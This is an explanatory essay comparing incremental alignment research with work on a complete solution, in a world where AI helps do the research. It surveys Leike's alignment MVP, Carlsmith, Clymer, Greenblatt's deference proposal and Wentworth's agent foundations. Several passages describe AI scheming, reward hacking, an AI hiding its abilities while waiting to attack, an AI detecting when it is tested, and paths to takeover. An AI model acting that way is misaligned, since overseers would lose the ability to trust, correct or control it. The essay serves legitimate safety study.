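# Incremental Alignment Work or a Complete Solution, If AI Will Help Do the Research

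## The two kinds of work, and why AI help changes the comparison

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their operators want. Paul Christiano, one of the field's early theorists, gave a widely used definition in 2018: an AI is aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition concerns the AI's motive, not its competence or morality. As Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* points out, an aligned AI could try to meet its user's demands and be too stupid to succeed, or it could run a massive phishing attack for a ruthless scammer.

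The hardest case is superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gives the basic reason. A standard way to align a chatbot is to train it on human feedback: people rate the model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This works only as far as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones, and people will not reliably manage that with a system much smarter than they are. Past that point a model can score well without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. It could also be scheming, which Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. (On their definition, a model that now and then cheats on a coding test is not thereby a schemer.)

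Nobody yet has a method known to work for aligning superintelligence. Many alignment researchers expect AI systems to do much of the work of finding one, which complicates an older disagreement about what people should do in the meantime. Some favour incremental work, which means improving alignment methods step by step on existing or next-generation models, without claiming that these methods suffice for superintelligence. Others favour work on a complete solution, a method or theory meant to keep AI systems safe however capable they become.

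### What "prosaic" means

People often use "prosaic alignment" as another name for incremental work. This is a mistake, and it hides one of the main options.

Christiano introduced the term "prosaic" in 2016 to describe artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as able as a person across most tasks) that people build with existing machine-learning techniques, without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. Prosaic alignment means aligning that kind of AGI. He put the chance of prosaic AGI above 10%, which sounded bolder then than it does now.

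Christiano pictured a reinforcement-learning system running an organisation for profit, outcompeting human firms, influencing governments, and eventually growing too powerful for its shareholders or the police to restrain. Patching a current chatbot does not address that problem. He wanted methods that use ordinary machine learning and keep working at very high levels of capability, so prosaic alignment in his sense can be work on a complete solution.

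Christiano also answered people who would rather wait until the real systems arrive. Suppose the right approach depends on some unknown detail of future AI, and the most likely version of that detail has probability *p*. A researcher who bets on that version does useful work with probability *p*, so knowing the detail in advance would speed up progress by a factor of at most 1/*p*. If *p* is a quarter, not knowing it slows progress by at most a factor of four, which is bad but no reason to stop. Christiano allowed that experimenting on the finished systems might make researchers several times more efficient. Present-day plans depend on a much larger multiplier, because the systems are supposed to do the research.

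### Two distinctions that cross

Researchers do both incremental work and work toward a complete solution, and they pursue each both by training and testing models and by theory.

| | Incremental work | Work on a complete solution |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine-learning practice** | Finding out which parts of Gemini's training shape its safety | Training models to expose each other's errors to a human judge |
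| **Theory** | A formal measure of how much a model can reason out of sight | Agent foundations |

The top-left cell is the easiest to recognise. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe how their safety team at Google DeepMind studies the later stages of training for Gemini, the company's main model. The team has examined how training on example answers affects the model's safety and why simple filters on those examples fail. It also tries to get its improvements into the released product.

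Debate, at the top right, is a form of scalable oversight, which Google DeepMind calls "amplified oversight". These methods help people supervise AI work they could not judge unaided. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sketches a version in which developers train two copies of a model to point out flaws in each other's output to a human judge. If one copy slips in a subtle error, the other gains by explaining it. The goal is feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all of the AI's reasons and had unlimited time to reflect, no matter how capable the AI is. Taylor et al. (2016), in a machine-learning agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), frame this requirement as a test that a solution fails in the long term if it depends on the AI not knowing some discoverable fact or being unable to come up with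 a particular strategy. Many safety measures that work well today would fail that test.

Theory can be incremental too. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor what they write. Shah and Farquhar's team argues that on hard tasks a model has to reason in writing to get the answer right, so the text should be informative. A new model design might weaken that argument by letting models do more of their reasoning internally. The team defined "opaque serial depth", a formal quantity that indicates how far the argument still applies to a given design. This theory is meant for the next few generations of models and isn't guaranteed to hold for superintelligence.

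Finally, agent foundations is theoretical research on what goals, agency and rational choice are, meant to ground a complete solution. Some researchers, especially at MIRI, held in 2016 that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible and that people would first need to understand intelligence much more deeply. In a similar spirit, researchers at Google DeepMind proved that any generally competent agent must have learned a model of its world, and that an observer can identify that model from the agent's behaviour. The theorem applies to competent agents of any design, which is the attraction of this kind of work. Shah and Farquhar also hope it will lead to practical tools for AI agents, so the categories in the table overlap somewhat.

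Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, can be either kind of work. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an interview with Daniel Filan, Leike, who co-led OpenAI's alignment effort in 2023, compared it to having a perfect brain scanner, since researchers can measure and alter every artificial neuron. He also said that the measurements are hard to interpret, because a network spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts. Interpretability is incremental work when researchers use it to investigate one model's suspicious behaviour. Shah, Irpan and colleagues also describe a far more ambitious use, in which researchers understand a model well enough to certify that it produces only safe outputs without trying every input. They think the field is far from being able to do this.

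### Three degrees of AI help

"AI will do the research" can mean several things, and the value of work done today depends heavily on which.

At the low end, AI systems are tools that speed up human researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes this use within the company in detail, though it covers AI research in general and not just alignment. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. People still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided what to deploy. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

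Leike told Filan that he would want AI to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research, and simple arithmetic explains why he aimed so high. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work, and the human part remains the bottleneck, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). Automating half the work only doubles output. At 90% the factor is ten, at 99% a hundred, and at 99.9% a thousand. The formula generously assumes that the automated part takes people no time, even to check. Most of the gain also comes from automating the last few per cent of tasks, which are likely to be the awkward ones. Leike expected general progress in machine learning to automate the writing and running of experiments, but he thought alignment researchers had to work on automating the decision about which experiments would help with alignment.

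An alignment MVP (minimal viable product) is a more demanding idea: an AI aligned and capable enough to speed up the research needed to align stronger AI. It need not be superintelligent, and its makers need not know how to align a superintelligence, which is the core of Leike's case for building one. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, describe how the process would continue. Many copies of the current system, Agent *N*, work with human researchers to align its successor, Agent *N*+1. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, here an estimate of the probability that Agent *N*+1 is not scheming, given all the evidence. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent *N*+1, which then helps assess Agent *N*+2. The hope is that the gap between each agent and its successor stays small enough for the current agent to help bridge it. The chain has to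 begin with an Agent 0 that is not scheming, and there is no earlier trusted agent to help assess it.

The far end is hand-off, when humans no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring the quality or safety of alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues describe a late stage of automation close to this, in which agents invent new lines of research and new measures of success, and increasingly write the safety assessments, while humans evaluate the results as a funding body evaluates its grants. Hand-off has not happened as long as that evaluation still catches serious mistakes. But it could happen without anyone deciding on it, if people keep approving work they can no longer follow. The alignment researchers Transformer interviewed knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research independently, and no consensus on what "good enough" would mean.

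### How the idea became a company plan

OpenAI made automated alignment research official policy in July 2023, when it announced its Superalignment team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist. The team's goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which would then help align superintelligence step by step. To trust such a system, the team would need to train it on tasks too hard for humans to evaluate and search its behaviour and internals for problems. The team would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems and pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

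The team lasted about ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to the promised share of computing power, and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). One of them said the team never learned whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. Nobody ran the plan at the intended scale, so this history is poor evidence on whether it could work, but better evidence on how a safety team can fare when it has to compete for chips inside a company with products to ship.

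The idea persisted after the team ended. Leike now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team. Transformer reports that he thinks building a model that is as good as humans at alignment research, and more trustworthy, is a "much easier" target than aligning superhuman AI directly. In January 2026 he conceded that the field was still working "on easy mode", because its models were not yet really superhuman.

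OpenAI's goal has widened since 2023, when it proposed to build an alignment researcher. It is now building a general AI researcher that "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". In October 2025 the company announced that it wanted an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). It says it has reached the first goal, with a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system planned for March 2028 would set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision (Fortune, 2026). Because such a system would not be limited to alignment, it can also speed up the arrival of the more capable AI that needs aligning. OpenAI's chief executive and chief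 scientist nonetheless write in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) that sufficient progress on alignment will need AIs working alongside the company's researchers.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an April 2026 report, that alignment research has far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them, so time spent on one problem is taken from another. By August, Anthropic was describing automation as increasingly important for safety research to keep pace with AI that helps build its successors. Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, does not think faster safety research is enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for slower progress in capabilities so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up.

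Google DeepMind has been the most reserved of the three. Shah, Irpan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that alignment researchers should automate their work where feasible to accelerate it, but should not make automation their primary aim. They assumed that AI capabilities would grow without huge sudden jumps, and concluded that their methods only had to work for systems plausible over the next several increases in scale, not for arbitrarily capable ones. They considered agent foundations worth some effort because it could prove useful over a longer period.

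By July 2026 the same team had moved further towards incremental work. Shah and Farquhar recall that it used to favour conceptual approaches that it thought could scale to superintelligence. It avoided working on the alignment problems of current Gemini models because they took a lot of effort and seemed poor analogies for future risks. The team changed its approach because it now expects current models to resemble the future systems that will substantially accelerate AI research. It therefore thinks progress on aligning today's models has a good chance of carrying over to those systems.

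### What an extra year is worth

If humans had to do all the research and incremental methods stopped working somewhere short of superintelligence, people would have to solve the rest themselves. With AI help, the methods may only need to work as far as an alignment MVP. By contrast, AI help could weaken the case for working on a complete solution now, because at Leike's thousandfold multiplier, AI systems would do a researcher's year of work in about nine hours. But that speed only helps if the systems are trustworthy, if people can tell whether the answer is right, and if there is still time to use it. Early theoretical work might improve the odds on each of those points, or give the systems a better place to start.

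So the comparison has to be between two futures that both include AI help. Suppose they differ only in that one researcher does an additional year of work today, and let *S* be the outcome in which people develop superintelligence safely. The value of the year is then

*P*(*S* with the extra year) − *P*(*S* without it).

The value of a researcher's year of work is the difference between what happens with it and what happens without it. Anything AI systems would have done anyway happens in both cases, so it doesn't add to that difference. The question is whether the difference is larger when the researcher spends the year on incremental work or on a complete solution.

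## The case for incremental work: build an AI good enough to continue the research

The best-known argument for spending that year on incremental work comes from Jan Leike, who published it in 2022 while working on OpenAI's alignment team. He argues that humanity can solve only a tiny share of all problems, and nobody knows whether that share includes a once-and-for-all solution to alignment. Researchers who aim directly for one may be attempting something they can't achieve. Leike proposed a smaller target, the alignment MVP, that could still lead to a complete solution if one exists.

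### Why a modest system might be enough

Leike thought an MVP would have to be much more capable than the language models of 2022, but no smarter than the best human experts. Its advantage would come from working faster and trying many things in parallel. He asked readers to imagine the best of 100 alignment ideas from a future language model, and then the best of a million. The larger sample helps only if somebody can pick out the good idea. Leike believed that judging an idea is often easier than coming up with it, but many of his critics disagree.

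He also thought the MVP didn't have to be fully aligned. An AI can be very useful for alignment research without acting in the world or using the open internet, and it doesn't have to tell its operators everything it knows as long as it sometimes tells them something helpful. People also wouldn't need fundamentally new ideas to build it. If they can recognise a good alignment proposal, perhaps with help from AIs they trust, then training on human feedback and its known extensions might align the system well enough. Leike added that if people can't recognise a good proposal from an AI, they will also struggle to recognise one from a colleague.

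The last part of the argument concerns the shortage of alignment researchers, which Anthropic's researchers still described in 2026. An organisation with an MVP could get more alignment research by spending money on computing power, so it would no longer have to wait for more researchers.

The premise about limited access has become the least realistic. Leike was picturing something like an adviser. In the chain of agents that Bowkis and colleagues describe, the AIs take over primary responsibility for the research once they outperform people at every relevant task. These agents have far more chances to do damage than an adviser, and their unintentional mistakes matter more. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments even if no agent is scheming. The agents would therefore have to be better aligned than Leike's adviser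 to count as "sufficiently aligned."

One serious drawback, which Leike conceded, is that a system very close to an alignment MVP might speed up AI progress more than it speeds up alignment. People doing empirical alignment research, which tests claims by experiments on models, spend most of their time on the same activities as ordinary machine-learning researchers, so an AI that can do one kind of research can probably do the other. Leike's defence was that AI would automate machine-learning research anyway once models were capable enough, in which case work on an MVP wouldn't change the overall pace. That may clear the people building the MVP of blame, but alignment would still fall behind if AI multiplied capabilities research by twenty and alignment research by ten.

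### Two routes to an aligned superintelligence

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a more formal argument for aiming at an MVP in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence. On the "humans-only path", people use only human labour to work out how to build one. On the other, they first build an MVP and then use its help. Carlsmith's MVP has to meet a higher standard than Leike's, because it must safely perform every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts.

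His argument has three steps:

1. An aligned superintelligence would itself count as an MVP. Weaker systems could count too, and they should be no harder to align.
2. So if people can work out how to build an aligned superintelligence, they can also work out how to build an MVP.
3. If people could finish the job alone, they could also finish it with an MVP helping them.

The MVP route is therefore open whenever the humans-only route is, and it might also be open when people could never build a safe superintelligence by themselves. Where both routes are open, Carlsmith expects the MVP route to be faster and more likely to succeed with the same resources. He admits that getting AI help isn't always efficient, as with building an AI to fold your laundry. Getting AI help makes sense when the task is hard to do alone, the AI would help a lot, and building the AI is much easier than doing the task.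 He thinks alignment plausibly meets these conditions.

Carlsmith also objects to the complaint that companies want AIs to do their "alignment homework". People rarely complain that AIs will do our cancer research homework, and everyone expects AI companies to automate capabilities research on the way to superintelligence.

Someone could accept the three steps in principle and still spend the year on agent foundations. If people can solve the whole problem themselves, they can also build an MVP, but perhaps only by using what they learned while working on a complete solution. To get from the MVP route to incremental work, Carlsmith therefore needs a separate claim about what building an MVP takes. He is "cautiously optimistic" that it won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test empirically, and he thinks it will mainly take a great deal of the empirical research that people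 are already doing.

Carlsmith points out that people wouldn't necessarily need to do a lot of physics to build an AI that automates physics, so automating conceptual research without doing much of it first need not be circular. The analogy works better for making an AI researcher capable than for deciding whether to trust it. People have to judge whether an AI alignment researcher is honest before they rely on its research, and that is itself an alignment question, whereas an AI physicist's honesty isn't a physics question. Carlsmith partly grants this, saying that judging an MVP safe is to some extent a conceptual project because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk.

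Carlsmith also sees a serious risk that people will have an MVP and still fail because they run out of time. But he expects AIs that could take control from humans to be capable of top-level alignment research too, so somebody will probably have useful AIs for at least a while before humans lose control. A commenter on the essay disputed this, arguing that a million fast-thinking AIs with Stalin's abilities would probably have a better chance of seizing power than of solving alignment. Safety restrictions would also hinder the AIs doing alignment research but not AIs attempting a takeover. Carlsmith accepted that AIs at some capability levels may be able to take over but not do the research, though he doesn't consider this the central case.

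Another commenter thought humans might build superintelligence directly by finding a new learning algorithm, as they did with the superhuman game-playing system AlphaZero. There might then be no period in which roughly human-level AIs could help. Carlsmith replied that he had perhaps taken for granted that companies would automate AI research first. So far events fit his assumption fairly well, given how much of OpenAI's research labour AI agents already provide, but a new algorithm could still change that.

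The comments also returned to the drawback that Leike conceded. Capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research, because people can ultimately check it against revenue or chip production but must rely on fallible judgement to evaluate alignment. If so, no amount of work on automating alignment removes the problem. Carlsmith called this very possible, and thinks it makes restraint on capabilities extremely important even if people do automate alignment research.

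### Which work comes before the MVP?

One commenter was "mildly concerned" that Carlsmith was playing an unintentional shell game, moving the difficult alignment work back and forth between the period before the MVP and the period after it, which makes it hard to tell when that work would be done.

The MVP sounds fairly limited when the question is whether people can build it, since humans still take part in the process and the AIs might only perform short tasks. But in claims about what it can achieve, it does everything a top researcher does, quickly enough to turn large amounts of computing power into large amounts of research. That includes making sure all the pieces add up to a coherent plan, which seems to require more than a short task.

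Carlsmith replied that readers could assume the harder version, in which the MVP is an AI ready for hand-off that has to make and pursue coherent long-term plans. He didn't think this changed his analysis much. He added that human involvement needn't slow the research down if people let it run and intervene only when they find a problem. He also said that an AI doesn't need long-term goals of its own to judge a long-term plan, since it could do that in five minutes for a short-term reward such as a piece of candy.

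This settles what an MVP is, but it means Carlsmith's cautious optimism about empirical research now has to apply to an AI that is ready for hand-off, which is a much stronger claim. The commenter had already disagreed with that optimism, and suspected this was because they were imagining a more capable MVP than Carlsmith was. A more capable MVP could do more of the hard work, but it is harder to build, and people have to align it first, without its help.

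### Training an AI to do research people can't do

A very capable MVP would have to do research that its trainers don't know how to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth are prominent sceptics of automated alignment research. Joshua Clymer, in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025), summarises their concern as "garbage-in, garbage-out". If people who are confused about alignment train an AI to do alignment research, the AI may repeat their confusions in a more persuasive form.

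Clymer proposes training the AI in how to find things out and to report its findings about as faithfully as a top human expert would. Graders would score how an agent updates on evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties. Because graders might reward agents for agreeing with them, developers would choose questions on which the graders have few preconceptions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment rather than whether guns should be legal. Developers would also train several agents under slightly different conditions and consult all of them on important decisions, such as whether to deploy a model. The agents would do the equivalent of many months of human research and debate before giving a combined answer.

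He compares the graders to sweepers in curling, who brush the ice in front of a sliding stone. Sweepers can influence where the stone goes, but they don't place it on the target. Similarly, graders would only need to recognise good steps towards better beliefs, without already holding the right beliefs themselves.

Clymer wants developers to check that this works. They could hold back training data from after 2020 and see whether the agents make superhuman forecasts or rediscover key results in major research fields. This is a good test because the agents can't pass by repeating the graders' opinions. It would be less decisive for alignment itself, where, as Carlsmith notes, people disagree about which existing research is good.

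Clymer says the proposal depends on the agents not being egregiously misaligned at the start and not becoming so as the research gets harder. He means that they mostly do their jobs in earnest, about as well as the people they would replace. If that holds, he argues, relying on the agents is no worse than relying on those people. He concludes that safety researchers should mainly work on detecting and avoiding egregious misalignment in AIs that are roughly competitive with humans. He considers much of the research on getting knowledge out of superhuman AIs "of questionable value".

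Jeremy Gillen, a critic of this approach, objected in the comments that Clymer had skipped the messy cases between an earnest worker and a schemer. He said a trained agent might be unsure what it wants, and its goals might depend heavily on its environment, as status-seeking does. He saw no reason to expect a group of such agents to bring one another back to what their developers intended.

Clymer responded that human societies are also full of people with conflicting goals, yet their institutions tend to improve over time. He also expected to make AIs a lot more aligned than most humans, since Anthropic's Claude already seems to care about the law more than most people do. But Gillen thought that most groups of humans given the task of solving alignment would eventually decide to do something else, and that an AI's law-abiding behaviour today is weak evidence of what it will pursue after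 it has had the chance to reflect on its goals. His objection is strongest against hand-off, when nobody is left to notice the AIs' goals drifting, and much weaker against using AIs for a few days at a time on work that people then review.

### How much ordinary research could achieve

In the same discussion, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research similarly distinguished the goal of speeding up safety research from that of making AIs that people are happy to defer to completely. He thought that AIs that could complete week-long machine-learning tasks by themselves, even without having any interesting ideas, could plausibly make safety work five to ten times faster if they were cheap and fast enough. OpenAI's systems already finish multi-day tasks, so such AIs are no longer far-fetched.

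Gillen replied that such a speed-up requires more than 90% of the work to consist of tasks like these. His figure is reasonable. Automating 80% to 90% of the work would be enough if using the AIs took people no time, but people have to communicate with them and correct their mistakes. He allowed that some safety work might be like this, but said "real alignment" is different because it involves a human coming to understand intelligence and agency deeply.

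Greenblatt thinks people can make AI much safer without this understanding. He guessed that the risk of an AI takeover would fall from 50% to 5% if people did a very good job on huge amounts of "prosaic and relatively unenlightened ML [machine learning] research" at the relevant time. They would also need powerful AIs to experiment on and some additional conceptual work that doesn't require deep understanding.

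Gillen thought a 90% reduction couldn't be right, because the measures would tend to work or fail together. As a toy calculation, suppose AIs would otherwise take over in half of cases, and each safety measure independently prevents half of the remaining takeovers. Four measures would then cut the risk from 50% to about 3%. But if there is also a 30% chance that every measure fails for the same reason, for example because the AI can tell when people are testing it, the risk can't fall below 15%, however many measures people add. To reach Greenblatt's 5%, the chance of a shared failure has to be 10% or less. Gillen also expected people to make mistakes in containing the AIs that ran the experiments, which would increase the risk.

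Gillen also accused Greenblatt of guessing, without justification, that ordinary machine-learning research makes up a very large fraction of the work needed to solve alignment. He said that if Greenblatt knew of a path to solving alignment through such research, he should write it down and ask a funder to spend a billion dollars putting every capable researcher on it immediately.

Greenblatt replied that he didn't really think in terms of the work necessary to solve alignment, but had a long list of things that would each reduce the risk. Some were worth doing now, but many would be much easier with powerful AIs to experiment on. Money alone wouldn't get the work done, because it was too hard to check. Gillen said Greenblatt should therefore also worry about whether he could get AIs to do it. Greenblatt still expected AIs to be easier to direct, on net, than the machine-learning community.

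After seeing a draft of the list, Gillen accepted that much of the work couldn't start yet. He found some of the ideas reasonable, but others alarmed him, especially those in which a misaligned but contained AI would run experiments on training another AI. By the end, both agreed that the matter was unclear, and Greenblatt called his view his current best guess.

Most of that reduction would come from research that people and AIs do later, so the 50% and 5% don't measure the value of incremental work done today. A year of work now gets credit only for how much it helps that later research, for example by running an experiment worth running in advance or by having a method ready when the powerful AIs arrive.

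### Deferring to AIs in a hurry

Greenblatt took up the question of full deference to AIs in 2026, in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* By deference he means that AIs do virtually all the work of developing safer and more capable successors, manage outside dangers such as rival AI projects, and make the strategic decisions. This is broader than handing off alignment research alone. He thinks that deferring in a rush poses huge risks and that gaining more time would be highly preferable. But if people can't gain more time, he thinks rushed deference is likely their best available strategy.

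He advises deferring to AIs only slightly above the minimum ability required, which would probably be qualitatively no more capable than top human experts, though they might run more than 30 times faster than people. Smarter AIs are more likely to scheme, and he expects their work also becomes harder to oversee past some point.

These AIs wouldn't have to be perfect. Greenblatt hopes for what he calls a "Basin of Good Deference", in which initial AIs that are aligned, wise and competent enough make their successors more so, and the process keeps correcting itself. He is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but less sure how hard it is to get into.

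Staying in the basin takes work. Greenblatt uses the word "tax" for the ratio of the effort AIs spend keeping their successors fit for deference to the effort they spend making them more capable. The tax could be negligible or well over 100%, in which case most of the AIs' effort would go to safety. A developer with a lead over its rivals has time for this safety work. Greenblatt guesses that with a good start and a lead of perhaps one month, the AIs would have more than a 90% chance of managing the risks successfully.

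In that estimate, Greenblatt mostly assumes that other work has dealt with scheming, though he thinks avoiding it is a large fraction of the difficulty. He also sets aside other problems that could make tests of behaviour very misleading. If the chance of a good start were only 50%, a 90% chance of success afterwards would give 45% overall. Raising the chance of a good start to 60% would bring the total to 54%, so incremental work on detecting and preventing scheming could help considerably. But Greenblatt also wants the AIs to be good at confusing, "philosophically loaded" tasks with poor feedback, and experiments on current models are much less directly relevant to that.

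### AI help as hiring

Rohin Shah, of Google DeepMind, doesn't think incremental work has to be justified by a grand plan for handing research off to AI. He disputes the claim that every AI company intends to have AIs do its alignment research for it, at least as a description of Google DeepMind. He compares using AI to hiring people, which nobody would call his safety plan. There is a lot of work to do, and he wants the most competent people he can hire, including people more competent than he is. Some hires might be disruptive, and others might produce work that looks good only because he is bad at evaluating it. He thinks these risks are more severe with AI, but he doesn't think they change the basic picture.

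To the extent Shah has a plan, it is to forecast capabilities and risks for some time ahead, work out how to address them, and repeat. He agrees that at some point a method that works on AIs that can't take over will also have to work on AIs that can. But he thinks that gap is much smaller than the one between Gemini 3 and a superintelligence, which makes improving current methods more attractive.

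One reply extended the comparison by supposing that the new hire comes as ten thousand copies, each thinking 50 times faster than everyone else, and that some of them work in human resources. If they turn out to be untrustworthy, they will hire more like themselves, and a single poor decision could ruin the organisation. Shah answered that the chief executive of Google is already in a fairly similar position. He also thought that people overestimate how aligned ordinary employees are, since many flatter and mislead their managers. He added that developers have far more ways to correct an AI than an employee. If these were the only problems with AI-driven alignment research, he said, he would be optimistic enough to work on something else. He agreed that the evidence so far shouldn't ease worries about scheming much, because the AIs still weren't very capable.

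The comparison with a large company also understates how similar the copies are. Gillen's point about correlated failures applies again here, because ten thousand copies of one model will usually have the same hidden flaws, which is unlikely among ten thousand people hired separately.

In 2022, Paul Christiano responded to Leike's argument by saying that building weak AI systems to help with alignment was extremely important, even though his own research aimed at a complete solution. He called it a significant part of his optimism and a major reason why his own work might not matter. He saw many ways in which delegating alignment could fail, but overall he judged that making sure people can get good alignment research out of early AI systems was "comparably important" to doing alignment themselves. He thought the best argument for researchers doing alignment themselves was that doing a lot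 of it is a good way to learn how to automate it. Even then, he wrote, they should spend a significant fraction of their time on the automation.

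## The case for working on a complete solution ourselves

Christiano valued human alignment research partly as practice for automating it. Some researchers go further and think people have to do much of the work themselves, or at least start on it well before AI can take over. Their four arguments don't all support spending a researcher's time in the same way.

### Measures that break when an AI optimises them

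In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), John Wentworth explains why so much theoretical alignment research sounds like philosophy. He starts from the "obvious stupid idea" of having people label plans and outcomes as good or bad, then training an AI to pursue the good ones. Training on human feedback is one version of this. It can fail because people sometimes label bad things as good, so the AI learns to produce whatever looks good to them. It can also fail with perfect labels, if the AI learns a different goal that happened to agree with them during training. Similarly, humans use condoms even though evolution selected them for reproduction.

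Neither problem is a disaster in a weak system, which still does roughly what people wanted. The trouble comes when a powerful system optimises hard for a flawed measure. Under Goodhart's law, a measure of something valuable stops being a good measure once somebody optimises it. Wentworth illustrates this with a story about a Soviet nail factory. Planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, so it produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. They switched to rewarding total weight and got lumps of steel.

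Many people conclude that every measure is imperfect and will eventually break. Wentworth thinks this is basically wrong, and his counterexample is an electronic device that might leak secrets by radio. Its designers could require the leaked signal to have zero correlation with the signal inside. To see how that fails, suppose the inside signal *X* is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the device leaks *Y* = *X*². (These numbers are not Wentworth's.) The positive and negative values cancel, so the covariance, and with it the correlation, is zero:

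*E*[*XY*] − *E*[*X*]*E*[*Y*] = *E*[*X*³] − 0 = 0.

But the device still leaks even though it passes the test, because an eavesdropper can tell that *X* is 0 if they pick up a 0 and that it isn't if they pick up a 1.

A better requirement is zero mutual information, which is

*I*(*X*;*Y*) = Σ *P*(*x*,*y*) log₂ [*P*(*x*,*y*) / (*P*(*x*)*P*(*y*))].

For the leaky device, the mutual information is about 0.92 bits, out of the 1.58 bits in the inside signal. It is zero only when *P*(*x*,*y*) = *P*(*x*)*P*(*y*) for every pair of values, which means that hearing *Y* never changes the odds on *X*. An eavesdropper then can't learn anything about the inside signal from the radio signal, however clever the method. Wentworth calls a mathematical formulation this robust a "True Name". Zero mutual information only rules out leaks through the radio signal, so an eavesdropper could still get the information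 another way, such as by bribing an engineer.

For alignment, Wentworth wants a True Name for human values, or for something that points to them. A substitute such as corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, might also work. He also wants True Names for optimisers and goals, so that researchers could check a trained system for unintended goals. People who try to define these things soon find that they need to define abstraction, world models and counterfactuals first, which leads them to work on agent foundations. A proposed True Name passes the test if researchers can show, by both proof and experiment, that systems that fit it also have the other properties people expect of the concept.

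He concedes that people sometimes manage without one. Competitive markets and reputation led manufacturers to make decent nails long before anyone had a mathematical theory of markets. The one-time pad, a cipher that uses each random key only once, was obviously secure well before anybody could prove it. But people also repeatedly got markets and encryption badly wrong. Since a misaligned AI's results look fine at first, people who had adopted a bad method wouldn't find out until it was too late.

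Christiano agrees with much of this. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he writes that there is probably no reward he would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to optimise as hard as possible. He is most hopeful about rewards that get smarter alongside the AI being trained, because such a reward only has to withstand the AI optimising it at the time, not every possible AI. He also thinks animal breeding is a better comparison for AI training than evolution, because developers can shape training deliberately. If the smartest friendly people carefully bred humans for friendliness, he thinks the breeding would plausibly keep working until far beyond current human abilities.

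This reply works better for an alignment MVP than for a superintelligence, since a roughly human-level researcher applies much less optimization pressure to its measure. Wentworth gives good reason to expect that a fixed, imprecise measure will fail eventually, but he doesn't show that it will fail before AI becomes useful for alignment research, or that humans must find the replacement themselves. To rule out asking AIs for True Names, he needs the further claim that reviewers who reward promising-looking proposals will also reward proposals that fool them.

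### Is a helpful AI already a dangerous one?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, object more directly to relying on AI help. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviews their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its online supplement. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AIs could help with interpretability, but point out that seeing a problem doesn't fix it. They think an AI that could discover by itself how to align superintelligence "would itself be too smart, too dangerous, and would not be trustworthy."

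If AIs become able to overpower humanity before they can solve alignment, people will never be able to safely ask them for the solution. Yudkowsky and Soares add that success with weaker AIs won't carry over, because people can safely test an AI only if a failed test won't kill them, and an AI that could kill everyone would be operating under different conditions. They compare relying on such tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth. Kraus objects that they never explain why the two kinds of AI should be so sharply divided. If capabilities grow without a sudden jump, each generation could still help make the next one safe.

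Christiano replied to an earlier version of the argument in 2022. He expected AIs to become helpful with alignment gradually. They would suggest ideas, notice problems with them and propose changes, all in a small way, well before they could double the pace of AI research. By the time they could double it, he expected them to be able to greatly accelerate alignment research too. He also expected AIs to improve themselves by doing ordinary research, and to get gradually better at it. Because training rewards impressive-looking work, an AI that hid its abilities while waiting for a chance to attack would tend to lose out to one that used them. He therefore expected people to see many slightly less impressive systems before one that could defeat humanity.

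In a separate comment that year, Christiano gave roughly even odds that AIs would surpass humans at improving AI before the progress on alignment came. He also granted that early help doesn't remove the problem, because if humans can't solve alignment, it isn't obvious why AIs would.

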